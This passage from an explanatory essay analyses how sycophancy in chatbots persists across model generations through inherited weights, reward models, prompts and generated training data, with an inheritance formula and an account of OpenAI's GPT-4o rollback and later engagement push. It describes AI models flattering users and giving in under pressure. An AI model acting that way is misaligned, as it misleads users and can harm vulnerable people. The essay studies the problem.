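A trait can pass from one model to the next through weights, a reward model, a system prompt or training data. None of these requires training the chatbot on engagement.

The most direct way for user-influencing behavior to last is through inherited weights. An update that starts from the weights of the version now in use keeps whatever further training doesn't change. When Blank and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through its published training stages, the sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training, then stayed about the same through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

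Specific weaknesses also persist from one training stage to the next. Huang and Cai identified the 20% of questions on which the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu-3 gave in most under pressure. A list made from the model's previous training stage was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list made from another model with the same base and 20% for random guessing.

A company can also replace the chatbot but keep the reward model. Chai's reward model lengthened conversations by 37% with the company's own chatbot. With Pygmalion, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, it added about 38 percentage points. The reward model applied the same preferences to both chatbots. As its title indicates, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of reward models' biases to the pretrained models that engineers build them from.

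System prompts can outlast a model in the same way. In the GEPA experiments, prompts written for one small model also improved a stronger model from another company.

User-influencing behavior can also pass from one model to the next through training data, the least obvious route, because AI companies often use existing models to write examples for new ones. The data that made OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic contained about 260,000 pairs of responses. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of those. In half of all the pairs, the preferred response came from a model 22.5 times as sycophantic as the one that wrote the rejected response, and this difference was enough to affect how sycophantic OLMo-3-7B became.

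Across 15 models trained on different pairings, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had only a weak effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

Suppose a company selects a flattering chatbot because it retains users, then has that chatbot write the preferred examples for its successor. Ordinary training on those examples could make the successor more sycophantic, even if staff remove every flattering reply from the data.

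But the successor may become less sycophantic if the company uses the flattering chatbot's responses as the rejected examples instead of the preferred ones. Training on only the preferred responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as training on both preferred and rejected responses.

### How far repeated selection can go

A simple formula shows how much difference inheritance makes. Let x be the level of the trait in the shipped chatbot, in standard deviations above where it would be if nobody had selected on engagement. Let ρ be the share of this level that the next generation of candidates inherits on average, and let s be the shift that each new choice adds. The level after the next launch is:

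x′ = ρx + s

The trait stops rising when each choice adds exactly as much as inheritance loses. Setting x′ equal to x gives:

limit = s/(1 − ρ)

The next table uses the shift of 0.47 standard deviations from the five-variant example. The last column shows how much of the trait remains if the company stops selecting on engagement after the trait has reached its limit (or, for ρ = 1, any level).

| Share inherited (ρ) | Level after 5 launches | Level after 20 launches | Limit | Share left 5 launches after selection stops |
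|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 4.13 | 4.7 | 59% |
| 1 | 2.35 | 9.4 | none | 100% |

If candidates inherit half the trait, repeated selection can at most double the effect of one choice, which would put the shipped chatbot at about the 83rd percentile of the original pool. If they inherit nine tenths, the effect can grow tenfold, to 4.7 standard deviations. To get that far in one launch, a company would have to build around 400,000 candidates and select directly for the trait using exact scores.

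Even with no inheritance, the trait stays at 0.47 for as long as the company keeps selecting on engagement. From outside, this looks the same as inheritance, because every new model has the trait. But the trait isn't entrenched, because it disappears the first time the company launches a model without selecting on engagement.

The formula assumes that every pool of candidates varies as much as the first and that more of the trait always helps. The second assumption is doubtful because a little flattery may bring people back while a lot may drive them away. In that case, s shrinks as x grows, and the trait levels off sooner.

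There seems to be no published measurement of ρ for a commercial chatbot, but there is one for a laboratory model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a small model to prefer owls. Each copy then continued lists of numbers, and a filter removed any output that contained words. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, had it write new numbers for the next copy, and repeated this for ten generations.

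The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first trained models mentioned them every time they were asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 56% after one generation and 21% after ten. After the first drop, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average, rising from 86% in the early generations to 93% in the later ones. If ρ, the share kept per generation, is 0.9, the limit is 4.7 standard deviations, but it would be only about 1.1 if every generation kept 56%, as the first did.

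These numbers are a rough guide at best, because they measure a preference for owls rather than flattery, and they are shares of answers rather than standard deviations. The researchers also picked two of the three starting models because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. In a company's data, ρ could be higher because the flattery might be explicit, or lower because the company would mix that data with a lot of other material.

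Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested seven traits, including sycophancy, by repeatedly training a model on its predecessor's replies. When each round started from the original model, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, a mystical, gushing tone lasted for at least 20 rounds. Traits rarely grew stronger, and when they did, the writing usually became incoherent, in one case turning into rows of emojis.

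Roe and colleagues got different results when they used preference training and carried the weights forward from round to round. They always marked the newest model's replies as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who like each update better than the last. Traits then often kept growing, in some runs to an extreme, while the replies stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this growth. The researchers didn't test sycophancy in this part of the study, but they consider it a natural candidate for such growth because users may consistently prefer agreement.

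A company that builds each update on the last is similar to those runs, with ρ close to 1. Starting from a new base model probably lowers ρ, but not to zero if the company reuses its preference data, reward models and prompts.

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models an endless loop in which a company filters a chatbot's outputs, the public shares and keeps what it likes, and the next chatbot learns perfectly from what remains. If the company and the public have some favorite outputs in common, all others disappear exponentially fast. If they have none in common, the company decides which outputs survive, and the public can only choose among those. Flattery would therefore last if the company's filter let it through, but the public couldn't sustain it alone.

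### What happened after GPT-4o's sycophantic update

Selecting against a trait lowers the level at which it settles. If a company's testers remove a share k of the trait at every launch, that level becomes s/(1 − ρ + k). With ρ = 0.9, removing a tenth each time halves the level from 4.7 to 2.35 standard deviations.

OpenAI's response to the HH update is the best-documented attempt to get rid of sycophancy. The company withdrew HH and went back to the previous version, GG, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. When sycophancy comes with abilities a company wants to keep, this kind of correlated response can make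 it last even though the company is trying to get rid of it.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched HH, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI then sped up work on such tests. In August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The drop in sycophancy within four months of HH would be hard to explain if the trait were already firmly entrenched.

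However, tests for harm can easily be too small. OpenAI estimated after the GPT-5 launch that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the formula used to size a retention test, an A/B test would need about 560,000 users per arm to reliably detect a one-fifth increase in that rate. A company could therefore measure a candidate's effect on retention fairly well and still know little about its effect on the most vulnerable users.

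Some users also found GPT-5 cold and wanted the old behavior back. Within days of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI agreed to keep GPT-4o available to paying customers. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to select for whatever would bring more people back each day, soon after it had selected against sycophancy.

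OpenAI brought back some of GPT-4o's warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that the company considered users' preference for GPT-4o's style when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also let people choose a tone such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The warmth seems to have returned because OpenAI selected for it again in response to complaints, not because the newer models inherited it. Warmth isn't the same as sycophancy, and fans of GPT-4o still found GPT-5.2 cold. But the settings let users do some of the selecting, and the people most drawn to constant approval may be the ones who turn the warmth up.

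OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, or perhaps 100,000 people. People sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman that month. A small group can therefore put far more pressure on a company by protesting than through an A/B test, where 0.1% of users would hardly change the average.

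Some of these users tried to preserve GPT-4o's personality by setting up their own versions through OpenAI's API and using the original GPT-4o to train them. If this works, the personality can pass to new models without OpenAI selecting it again.
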